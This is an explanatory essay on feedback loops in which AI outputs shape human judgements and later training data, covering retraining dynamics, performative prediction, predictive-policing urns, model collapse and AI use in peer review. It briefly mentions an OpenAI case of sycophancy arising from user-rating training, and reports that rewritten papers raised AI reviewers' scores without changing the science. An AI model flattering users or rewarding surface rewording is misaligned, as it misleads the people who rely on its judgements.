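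Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to summarise a 40-page file on a damp flat, and it writes that the tenant reported the leak late. The file is ambiguous, because an engineer's note mentions an earlier phone call. She saves the summary. A month later, a colleague asks the assistant when the tenant reported the leak. The search may well find the summary first, because its wording closely matches the question, while the engineer's note reads "tel. re ceiling, no access". If so, the office will no longer be aware of the ambiguity, even though the original note is still on file.

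Whether a search system ranks machine-written text above human-written text will depend on the system and the documents. The company could check by putting original notes and AI summaries of the same cases in a test store, searching with questions that can be answered from either, and counting how often the search returns each. Ranking summaries higher would not always be harmful, since a good summary keeps people from misreading a long file. It is more dangerous when a mistaken summary ranks above the note that would correct it.

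Copying makes the problem worse because people may mistake several versions of one claim for separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the caseworker initially thinks the tenant is equally likely to have reported the leak late or on time, which means odds of 1 to 1. The assistant writes in its summary that the tenant reported it late. If the assistant is four times as likely to write this when it is true as when it is false (a likelihood ratio of 4), multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the report was late.

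Three colleagues then read the summary and each write a note saying that the tenant reported the leak late. A manager who finds the notes and doesn't know where they came from might treat them as independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. She would multiply 4 × 4 × 4 to get odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%. But the notes add no evidence beyond the summary, and if the summary is wrong, so are all three notes. The correct probability is still 80%, which means the chance of error is 1 in 5 rather than the roughly 1 in 65 she believes it to be.

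It would be different if one colleague had phoned the plumber. If the plumber's answer was three times as likely given a late report as given a prompt one, it would raise the odds of a late report from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. So the manager shouldn't ignore agreement among colleagues, but she needs to know which of them looked at something new.

Language models can make the manager's mistake too. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models invented reports about yes-or-no questions. The prompts identified which reports only repeated an earlier one, so the models should not have changed their answers after reading a repeat. The researchers had trained both models on examples with the correct probabilities, but after eight rounds of relayed reports the models' confidence had shifted by an average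 of about one unit of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift of that size would turn 80% into 92% or 60%, depending on its direction.

Training the models further on how related sets of reports should compare cut the shift by about 90%. They still responded to new observations about as accurately as before, so they had not simply learned to ignore later reports. Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which a more confident and more trusted model led people to relay its reports more often. The extra training reduced the drift there too.

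The study involved no real people or workplace documents, and its task was far tidier than a complaints archive. The researchers supplied the history of every report and did not address how to discover it. The housing company's store would have three notes with three names on them, and a model trained to use provenance can do little when nobody has recorded it.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

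AI outputs can return to training data through the public web, which developers use heavily for pre-training. This part of the route is the easiest to examine because anyone can sample the web. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports on a Pew Research Center study that ran an AI-text detector on English-language pages from the web archive Common Crawl. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among those published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The gap suggests that the share of AI text in a developer's training data depends heavily on how much older material the developer keeps.

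These percentages rest on the detector being accurate, and they don't show which pages a developer selected for training.

Developers disclose much less about what happens after pre-training. OpenAI says that it fine-tunes models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so text from earlier models enters the training data deliberately as well as by accident. In its account of the sycophancy case, OpenAI does not give the proportion of human-written and model-written responses, the number of user ratings or the weight those ratings carried. An outside researcher could therefore know that ratings influenced training but not estimate how much.

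Company archives are even more private. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a software firm whose AI assistant was trained on its support agents' own chats. The public knows the details because the researchers had access to the firm's data. A housing company that fine-tuned a model on its caseworkers' letters would have no obvious reason to disclose this, and tenants who received letters from the new model would be unlikely to find out.

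A contract can prevent some of this reuse. If the housing company's agreement with its vendor forbids training on customer data, the vendor is not allowed to train its models on the letters. But that clause alone would not stop the company from fine-tuning its own model on them, or its assistant from retrieving last month's summaries. It also might not cover a caseworker who pastes a complaint into a personal chatbot account, where the vendor's consumer terms apply and she may press thumbs-up on the reply.

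Even a cooperative organisation would find it hard to trace one judgement through the whole feedback loop. The caseworker knows whether she agreed with the draft, the company may know what she changed, and the vendor knows which data it trained on. An auditor would need all three pieces of information to establish that her acceptance of one model's suggestion had become a training example for the next.

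## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

If the housing company retrains its drafting model every year, each new model learns from judgements that the last one influenced. That influence might level off after a few rounds or keep growing. A toy model shows what determines which happens, although it leaves out almost everything about a real office.

### A small model of the loop

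Let *h* be the bias in people's judgements, in percentage points. An AI system trained on those judgements has a bias of *a* × *h*, where *a* is the amplification factor. In the next round, a share *w* of people's judgements follows the AI. People make the rest from a baseline bias, *h0*, which an independent check holds in place. The average bias in the next round is then:

next *h* = (1 − *w*) × *h0* + *w* × *a* × *h*

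Suppose *h0* is 3 points and *a* is 5, because Glickman and Sharot's network turned a bias of 3 points into one of 15. Suppose also that *w* is 0.1, which is a guess. The bias in people's judgements then rises from 3 points to 4.2, 4.8 and 5.1, approaching 5.4. Each round halves the remaining distance to 5.4 because *w* × *a* is 0.5.

As long as *w* × *a* is below 1, the bias settles at (1 − *w*) × *h0* / (1 − *w* × *a*). At 1 or above, the bias keeps growing until the AI's bias reaches the end of the scale. In the experiment with faces, that limit is 50 points, since a network can't answer "sad" more than 100% of the time. The table takes this limit into account.

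| Judgements that follow the AI | Bias in people's judgements settles at | AI's bias at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 points | 19 points |
| 10% | 5.4 points | 27 points |
| 15% | 10.1 points | 50 points |
| 20% | 12.4 points | 50 points |
| 30% | 17.1 points | 50 points |

Raising uptake from 10% to 15% nearly doubles the bias in people's judgements. But even when the AI calls every array sad, people call far fewer of them sad, because most of their judgements return to the baseline.

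If there is no independent check, and people who don't follow the AI start from last round's standard, the bias grows by a factor of 1 + *w* × (*a* − 1) per round, here 1.4. It rises from 3 to 4.2, 5.9, 8.2 and 11.5, and continues towards the ceiling. No level of uptake is safe in this version, because even if only 1% of judgements followed the AI, the bias would still grow by 4% a round and double in about 18 rounds.

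Both versions give 4.2 after the first round, so a single pass like Glickman and Sharot's can't tell them apart.

A real office is probably somewhere in between, with some judgements checked and others following custom. If an independent check returns a share *c* of judgements to the baseline, the bias settles only when *c* is larger than *w* × (*a* − 1). The share needed depends heavily on how much the AI amplifies. With the numbers above, the office would have to check more than 40% of its judgements, but if *a* were 1.2, just over 2% would do. A check that returns people to their old habits preserves the original 3 points. Checking against the right answer would instead make *h0* zero, and the bias would then die out whenever *w* × *a* is below 1.

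The model's least realistic assumption is that *a* is constant. In Glickman and Sharot's tests, the same kind of network had an *a* of about 1 with nearly accurate labels and about 17 with random ones. The loop can also change *a* as it runs by making people's labels more or less noisy. The value of *w* would change too, because caseworkers might stop trusting drafts that had become obviously too harsh.

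### The general theory of retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general theory of models that change the data they are supposed to predict. Suppose an organisation uses a model whose internal settings, or parameters, are θ. People react, and their reactions produce data with a distribution D(θ). The developer then retrains by choosing the parameters that fit this new data best:

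next θ = the parameters with the lowest average error on data from D(current θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this retraining process repeated risk minimisation. A model is stable if retraining leaves its parameters unchanged.

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss, or error measure, can change, and γ is the least the loss curves around its minimum. If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round reduces the distance to that model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value.

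If a model predicts only the average goodwill payment and the developer scores it by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε must be below 1. In other words, raising the suggested payment by £10 must raise what caseworkers pay by less than £10. This is the same kind of condition as *w* × *a* < 1 in the small model.

When ε is too large, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. Something similar could happen if the housing company predicted repeat complaints and phoned every tenant with a score above 50%. The calls might prevent the complaints, so the next model would learn that these tenants don't complain again, the company would stop calling, and the complaints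 would return. A fixed cut-off like this makes people's response to the predictions jump at the threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that a system can destabilise quickly when that response is not continuous.

The guarantee doesn't extend to most modern AI, because the loss of a large neural network does not have the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any one of its three assumptions fails. The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. Carry-over breaks this assumption, since a caseworker who has read drafts for two years may react differently from one who started last week. The runaway version of the small model, in which people start from last round's standard, therefore falls outside the theorem. *Performative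 Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the framework to the lender's problem from the previous section, in which the outcomes of refused applicants are missing.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues also use a biased coin, whose bias depends partly on the prediction, to show that a stable model need not have the lowest error. Their formula can be applied to an invented type of complaint for which caseworkers would offer a payment in 70% of cases if the model predicted 50%. The true payment rate would rise by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction rose above 50%.

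The stable prediction is 75%, because caseworkers who see it offer a payment in exactly 75% of cases. Retraining would not change this model. The model would look perfectly calibrated when tested against the office's decisions, even though caseworkers would offer a payment in only 70% of cases without it.

The prediction with the lowest squared error is higher still, at 83%. Caseworkers then offer a payment in about 77% of cases, so the prediction is too high. It still has the lowest error because moving decisions away from an even split makes them easier to predict. A developer who minimised error over the whole loop would be rewarded for making caseworkers more predictable.

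If the model's influence is weak, the stable model is close to the lowest-error model, and Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between them. But both models predict what caseworkers do, so neither measures how many of these tenants deserved a payment.

### When models copy the mix in their training data

The small model shows that amplification matters, and *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines what keeps it low. In each round of the paper's set-up, people label some new examples, the latest model labels others, and the developer adds both to the existing data and retrains the model.

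A model that always gives the most likely answer can amplify a bias in its data, as the network that judged faces did. In Taori and Hashimoto's illustration, two thirds of a set of pictures are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which label is right. If the model then labels an equal number of new pictures, it calls them all "nurse", and the share of "nurse" labels in the combined data rises from 67% to 83%. If the model instead chooses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, the share stays at 67%.

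Taori and Hashimoto call a learning method uniformly faithful if its models have roughly the same bias as their training data. The gap between the two biases determines how far the loop can drift. If each model is 1 point more biased than its data and supplies 80% of the new labels, the drift stops when the data are 4 points off and the model is 5 points off, because 80% of 5 is 4. If people supply half of the new labels, it stops when the data are 1 point off and the model is 2 points off. In general, the model's bias can grow to at most the gap multiplied by (*m* + *k*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of new human labels per round and *k* is the number of new model labels.

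In practice the gap varied widely between tasks. Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on a dataset in which half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share of pictures it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. This classifier always gave its most likely answer, but classifiers that fit their training data very closely can behave much like samplers. The classifier's accuracy rose by 1.6 points over the same period because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

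A second task asked models to label the people in pictures of activities such as cooking. For activities in which 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already gave that label 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. When people supplied half of the new labels, it still reached 95%. The labels for mostly male activities also became more male, so an overall count of men and women could have hidden much of the change.

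For text, the researchers compared two ways of generating sentences with GPT-2, a small early language model. Beam search looks for the most likely text overall, while nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likely candidates. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. With beam search, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text, which exceeded the limit given by their formula because beam search doesn't meet the formula's conditions. With nucleus sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

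Training the beam-search model for five times as long, until it nearly memorised its data, brought the final figure down to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the share of it that was memorised rose from 11% to 25%. That trade-off would be bad for the housing company, whose letters contain tenants' names and medical problems.

All these results assume that human labels never change. Taori and Hashimoto list this as a limitation, mainly because new products and events change what people photograph and write about. An office has a more basic problem, because *m* in their formula counts only labels that are independent of the model, and letters that caseworkers type without a draft may still be influenced by it. The company's real *m* could therefore be smaller than the count in its records.

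### Patrols, records and an urn

In the loops described so far, a model affects the labels. A model can also determine which cases people record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police.

Their simplest model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn. The urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, red for one neighbourhood and black for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide which neighbourhood to visit, then puts it back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

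When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of balls in the urn depends on chance and on the balls it started with, so nobody can tell from the split that the rates are equal. If the urn started with one ball for each neighbourhood, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the neighbourhood with 11%.

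But that result describes the very long run. In an urn that keeps every record, the total number of records would have to grow roughly 70-fold, on average, for the split to move from 50:50 to 40:60. Discarding old records speeds this up, because each new record then makes up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, to simulate an urn in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier district should have received 57% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over the 1,000 simulated days.

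Reports from residents weaken the effect because they arrive from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer is. If reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, and the crime rates are again 10% and 11%, the split of patrols no longer runs away. It settles with 46% of patrols in the quieter neighbourhood, which should have 48%. This improvement depends on residents reporting crimes at the true rate, whatever the police do. Appeals from tenants could weaken the effect in the complaints office in the same way, under a similar condition.

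Ensign and colleagues also devised a correction for crimes the officer discovers herself. They discard each record with a probability equal to the share of patrols its neighbourhood receives. Suppose both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10%, and over 100 days the officer spends 90 in one and 10 in the other. She finds nine crimes in the first and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves an average of 0.9 records from each neighbourhood, matching their equal crime rates.

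The correction changes only the input data, so it can work with software whose inner workings are secret. Ensign and colleagues tested it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system. With the correction, the share of patrols fluctuated around the right level, whereas without it the share varied wildly between runs and did not settle there.

A lender could similarly give more weight to repayment records from the kinds of applicants it rarely approves. But the lender has to know how likely each applicant was to be approved, and no weighting can help with a group it always refuses. The correction also assumes that the records are accurate. It can correct for an officer visiting one neighbourhood too often, but not for a change in what the officer counts as a crime. For the same reason, reweighting the complaints archive would not restore the caseworkers' original standard.

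### Replacing old data or adding to it

The forgetful urn resembles studies of model collapse that discard old data after each round, such as the work by Shumailov and colleagues. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding old data with adding each model's output to everything collected so far.

Researchers trained a series of small language models, starting with simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which served as the real data. Each model then wrote a new dataset as large as the original. When each new dataset replaced the previous one, the models' test error rose with every round. When the researchers kept all earlier data as well, the error stayed the same or fell. Extra data alone did not explain this, because models trained on larger datasets made up only of model output still got worse, although more slowly.

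In the same comparison, keeping old data also worked better for models that generate molecules and for models that generate faces. With faces, however, it slowed the decline without stopping it. The pictures still varied in obvious ways such as gender, but details like glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference by analysing simple linear models. Each round of training adds some random error. If each dataset replaces the last, the errors add up like 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. If data accumulate, each successive round contributes less error, and the total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65.

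*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse but still end up worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a second strategy, adding new real data in every round.

In the small model, accumulating data slows the runaway but does not stop the bias from rising when the human-generated data are no longer independent of the AI. Without an independent check, if each AI is trained on the judgements from all rounds so far, the bias in people's judgements rises from 3 to 4.2, 5.6, 7.2 and then 8.9. When each AI was trained on only the latest round, the bias reached 11.5 in the same number of rounds. It still rises with accumulation because the archive of old judgements directly affects only the AI, and people have no equivalent.

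Stopping retraining would not fully protect people either. An AI trained once, on the original judgements, would have a fixed bias of 15 points. If 10% of judgements followed it in every round and nothing reduced the bias in the others, people's bias would gradually approach 15 points as well.

### People who adapt to a fixed prediction

The studies of models described so far hold people fixed while the models change. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) instead kept the predictions fixed while people adapted.

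Their experiment is based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. One box always contains $1. A second contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only that box, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The money is already in place when she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking only the second. In the version relevant here, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. No real AI was involved. The "prediction" was always one box for some participants and both boxes for the others.

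The predictions' overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The predictions never changed, so the participants must have changed their choices. The entire trend came from the group for whom the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. In that group, the share of people who took only the second box kept falling, to 30.6% in the last round.

Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler explanation fits the trend just as well. The second box was always empty in that group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing, and many people presumably learned to take the dollar. They didn't need to trust the AI to do this, and their average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout.

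Either way, the result suggests that accuracy can be a misleading way to monitor a system. An organisation that saw its model's accuracy rise by 8.5 points might credit the latest update, even if the only change was that staff had come to behave as the model predicted. If a developer then retrained the model on those choices, the data would seem to confirm the original prediction.

### Diversity in ChatGPT conversations

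*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to find the whole loop outside a laboratory. It combines a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations to study "lock-in", a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

In the mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps making her own noisy measurements. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, which the users treat as independent evidence. They therefore count their own earlier beliefs twice, and the AI then learns from the inflated result. The manager in the previous section made a similar mistake with three notes based on one summary.

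The group converges on the right number if the number of users, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user's belief and the weight each user gives the AI's, is 1 or less. If the product is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

This complicates the lesson about independent checks, because these users keep collecting independent evidence. Above the threshold, double counting makes their confidence grow exponentially, so new measurements soon have almost no weight. New evidence therefore helps only if people let it count against what they already believe. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, which would make the threshold harder to reach in a large population.

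In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, the group moved towards an extreme position. But the instructions set how much the simulated people trusted the authority, and they received no new facts. Real people may not behave like that, and the model's own tendencies could have influenced which way the group moved.

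The real data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations from more than 167,000 users over 12 months on a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop were narrowing people's ideas, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when the site switched to a version of the model trained on newer human data.

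On their main measure, it did so after all three switches they could study. Other findings were less clear:

- Over the whole period, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.
- The most recent GPT-3.5 switch showed no reliable drop on several of the alternative measures.
- When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure was not one of them.

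Even a clear drop could have several explanations. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract different requests, so people might ask about fewer topics without holding narrower opinions. A measure based only on messages can't distinguish between the two. The study also lacks information about the new versions' training data, and a drop could follow a switch even if none of that data came from people an earlier version had influenced. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops happened and call for randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily.

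### Simulations in which people and AI both change

In most of the models above, people's reliance on AI is fixed. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023), it depends on what the AI produces. Each user has a preferred result, such as a style of writing, and decides how much effort to put into explaining it to the AI. Users with common tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves.

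People using AI produce less varied work than they would alone, and the next AI learns from that work. That AI is harder to steer towards unusual results, so some users stop trying and variety falls again. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenisation "death spiral".

Users can also interrupt the spiral. As the output becomes more uniform, some give the AI more detailed instructions and others abandon it, and both reactions put variety back into the data. In some cases, variety shrinks until people react, recovers for a while and then shrinks again. This suggests that letting staff easily adjust drafts, or write without them, would help keep an archive varied. However, the users in this model always know what they want, and using the AI never changes their preferences. A caseworker whose own preferences had moved towards the drafts would see no reason to correct them.

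Wu, Kang and colleagues also let people's abilities change in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (May 2026). Their model has three variables: human cognitive ability, data quality and AI capability. Ability grows when people do their own thinking and declines when they hand it to AI. Better human thinking improves the data, and better data improve the AI, while AI-generated content makes both the data and the AI worse.

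In Wu and colleagues' simulations, all three variables grow when reliance on AI is low and level off when it is moderate. When reliance is high, ability and data quality fall while the AI settles into producing output with little variety. They conclude that there is a critical level of reliance at which the system switches from improvement to decline. They state that they have not validated the model quantitatively, so it doesn't show where that level would lie for any real group of people.

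The equations give even less support for a sudden switch than this caveat implies. In the form used for the simulations, they have exactly one equilibrium for every level of reliance above zero, and it is always stable. As reliance increases, this equilibrium gets steadily worse, without a sudden switch from a good outcome to a bad one. The loop is also not closed, because the researchers set reliance in advance and neither the AI's capability nor the quality of the data affects human ability. To represent the complaints office, the equations would at least need reliance to rise as the tool's drafts improved and fall once caseworkers noticed that the tool was getting worse.

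## Peer review

Scientific journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. Researchers read each submission, list its strengths and weaknesses and usually score it. Peer review has the same four links as the complaints office, but outsiders can examine most of them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and scores online, and developers use them to train models that review papers.

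### How many reviews come from a model

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that a language model had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four conferences held in 2023 and 2024. They used reviews by experts and reviews by a model as reference texts, and calculated which mixture of the two best explained the wording of all the conference reviews together. The estimate applies to the whole collection and doesn't identify individual reviews that a model wrote or modified.

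The most widely quoted recent figure, 21%, is higher and concerns whole reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of reviews. Pangram, which published the analysis, sells AI-text detection. Its detector, EditLens, estimates how far a text has moved from what a person would have written and sorts it into one of five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a check, Emi ran it on reviews for ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

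In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) independently tested Pangram's detector. They had language models polish reviews written between 2013 and 2017, expand the reviews' main points or write new reviews of the same papers. The table gives results for the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

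| Origin of the review | Share the detector called AI-generated |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 93% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97% |

The third row matters most for the feedback loop. Those reviews were about four times as long as the points they started from, so the model wrote most of the words, but a person supplied the main criticisms. A reviewer who works this way has delegated the writing but perhaps not the judgement, and the detector gives much the same result as if she had delegated both. Saha and colleagues therefore warn that the 21% probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship.

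Careful polishing could explain only a little of the 21%. If people had written 40% of all reviews and used a model only to polish them, and the detector wrongly called 3% of those reviews AI-generated, that would add about one percentage point. But when Saha and colleagues asked models to polish a review, the models sometimes added new criticisms, especially if the prompt included the paper or didn't tell them to preserve the content. The detector called about 20% of such reviews AI-generated, which would add about eight points in the same example.

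*Sem-Detect* (2026) compares its detector with EditLens on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined by a model. Sem-Detect classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. Nobody knows the true origin of these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. By both counts, a model had some part in most of the reviews (56% for EditLens and 66% for Sem-Detect). It is much less certain how many reviewers let a model decide what they thought of a paper.

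### Whether AI reviews apply different criteria

Abdulhai and colleagues, who also ran the essay experiment described earlier, compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers. Each paper had one review that Pangram classed as entirely human-written and one as entirely AI-generated. They then used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned.

Human reviewers were 32% more likely than AI reviews to mention clarity as a strength, 58% more likely to mention it as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on relevance. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. These are relative differences, and some underlying rates are low. For example, clarity appeared as a strength in 17% of human reviews and roughly 12% of AI reviews.

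The AI reviews also gave higher scores. The averages in the paper's text are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3 points or about 7%. The abstract overstates this difference as a full point.

Every paper had a review of each kind, so differences between papers can't explain these results. This matters because Emi found that papers containing more AI-written text received lower scores. Differences between reviewers are harder to rule out. Reviewers who leave a review to a model may be busier, less expert in the topic or more lenient than those who write their own, and might have given higher scores without the model too. Reviewers who struggle with written English may use a model more and also say less about other people's prose. Emi argues that scores would be equal if AI merely reworded reviewers' opinions, but this holds only if reviewers who use AI would otherwise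 give the same scores as those who don't.

The labelling could also have affected the comparison. Emi found that AI reviews are longer, which gives them more room to mention reproducibility and scalability, and GPT-4o may detect points more easily when another model has set them out under headings. Neither would explain why AI reviews mention clarity less often, so that result seems the most likely to reflect a real difference in the text, though not necessarily in what the reviewer thought.

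*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) randomly assigned some of its 2026 papers and reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy allowing limited help. Scores, decisions and reviewer confidence were almost identical under the two policies, but reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive one. Random assignment removes the differences between reviewers, but the experiment tests the effect of the policy rather than of AI use itself.

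This suggests allowing limited help does not inflate scores by much. It doesn't show that a fully AI-generated review gets the same score as a human one, because both policies forbade reviewers to delegate the assessment and many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use it did not allow. Even if AI-generated reviews scored 0.3 points higher and the permissive policy raised their share by ten percentage points, the average score would rise by only 0.03 points.

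### Better reviews, but more alike

AI can write good peer reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard, who generated AI counterparts to 134 human reviews from a paid reviewing service. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The sample of pairs is small, and the study had not been peer reviewed. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push science towards conventional arguments and conclusions, because even if an AI review is better than any single human review, a second one from the same model can add little.

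In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews to measure how similar in meaning reviews of different papers were. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity averaged 0.486 among the reviews that Pangram had classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 among the others. The difference is small, but they found it in all 21 subject areas.

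The difference was larger when they had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for two AI reviews. The agents also reused stock questions. One built on Anthropic's Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. The agents' scores correlated moderately with one another (0.49) and only weakly with human scores (0.15). A committee that sees two AI reviews agree may therefore mistake the agreement for independent confirmation, as the manager did with three notes based on one summary.

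Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human or AI scores better predicted which papers ICLR accepted. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted one about 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71%. This is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the committee read these reviews before deciding and may have discounted the ones that looked machine-written. A typical paper also had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

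Authors can adapt to AI reviewers too. The researchers gave a language model each paper with its AI review and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher, though the science was unchanged. The new versions were also 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were. If conferences relied on AI reviews, authors would have a reason to rewrite their papers this way, and both papers and reviews would become more uniform.

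### Feedback after the reviewer has written a review

AI can also comment on a review that a person has written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at ICLR 2025, covering 44,831 reviews. About an hour after a reviewer in the feedback group submitted her review, a system built on Claude could send her private suggestions. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to propose new criticisms, and it did not see the reviewer's scores.

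Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. In a blind comparison, machine-learning researchers judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors afterwards and were more likely to change their scores.

The trial is good evidence that AI can help reviewers express and support a judgement. Selection for feedback added only 14 words to the average review. The paper's headline increase of 80 words applies to reviewers who chose to revise, and they were probably more conscientious to begin with. Longer discussions are also not necessarily better.

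Reviewers had to form an opinion before they saw anything from the model, which probably limited anchoring. But the published review is the revised version, and it doesn't show which sentences followed a suggestion. Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, and anyone who later trains a model on ICLR reviews would count the resulting text as human-generated data. The researchers did not store anything that identified the reviewers, so the trial also can't show whether the advice had a lasting effect on them.

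### Training a reviewer on another reviewer's output

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested what happens when AI reviews enter the training data. They built a chain of models in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023.
2. The resulting model wrote synthetic reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024.
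3. The researchers trained four successors on equal numbers of reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were synthetic and the rest official.
4. Each successor reviewed the same 2,000 papers, three times each. None of the models had trained on these papers.

The successors shared a starting point and training settings, so the planned difference between them was the share of synthetic reviews.

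| Synthetic share of training reviews | Rating 3 | Rating 6 | Rating entropy | Distance between reviews of the same paper | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.1% | 33.4% | 2.31 | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 8.9% | 43.3% | 2.14 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 100% | 11.2% | 40.0% | 2.18 | 0.142 | 0.579 |

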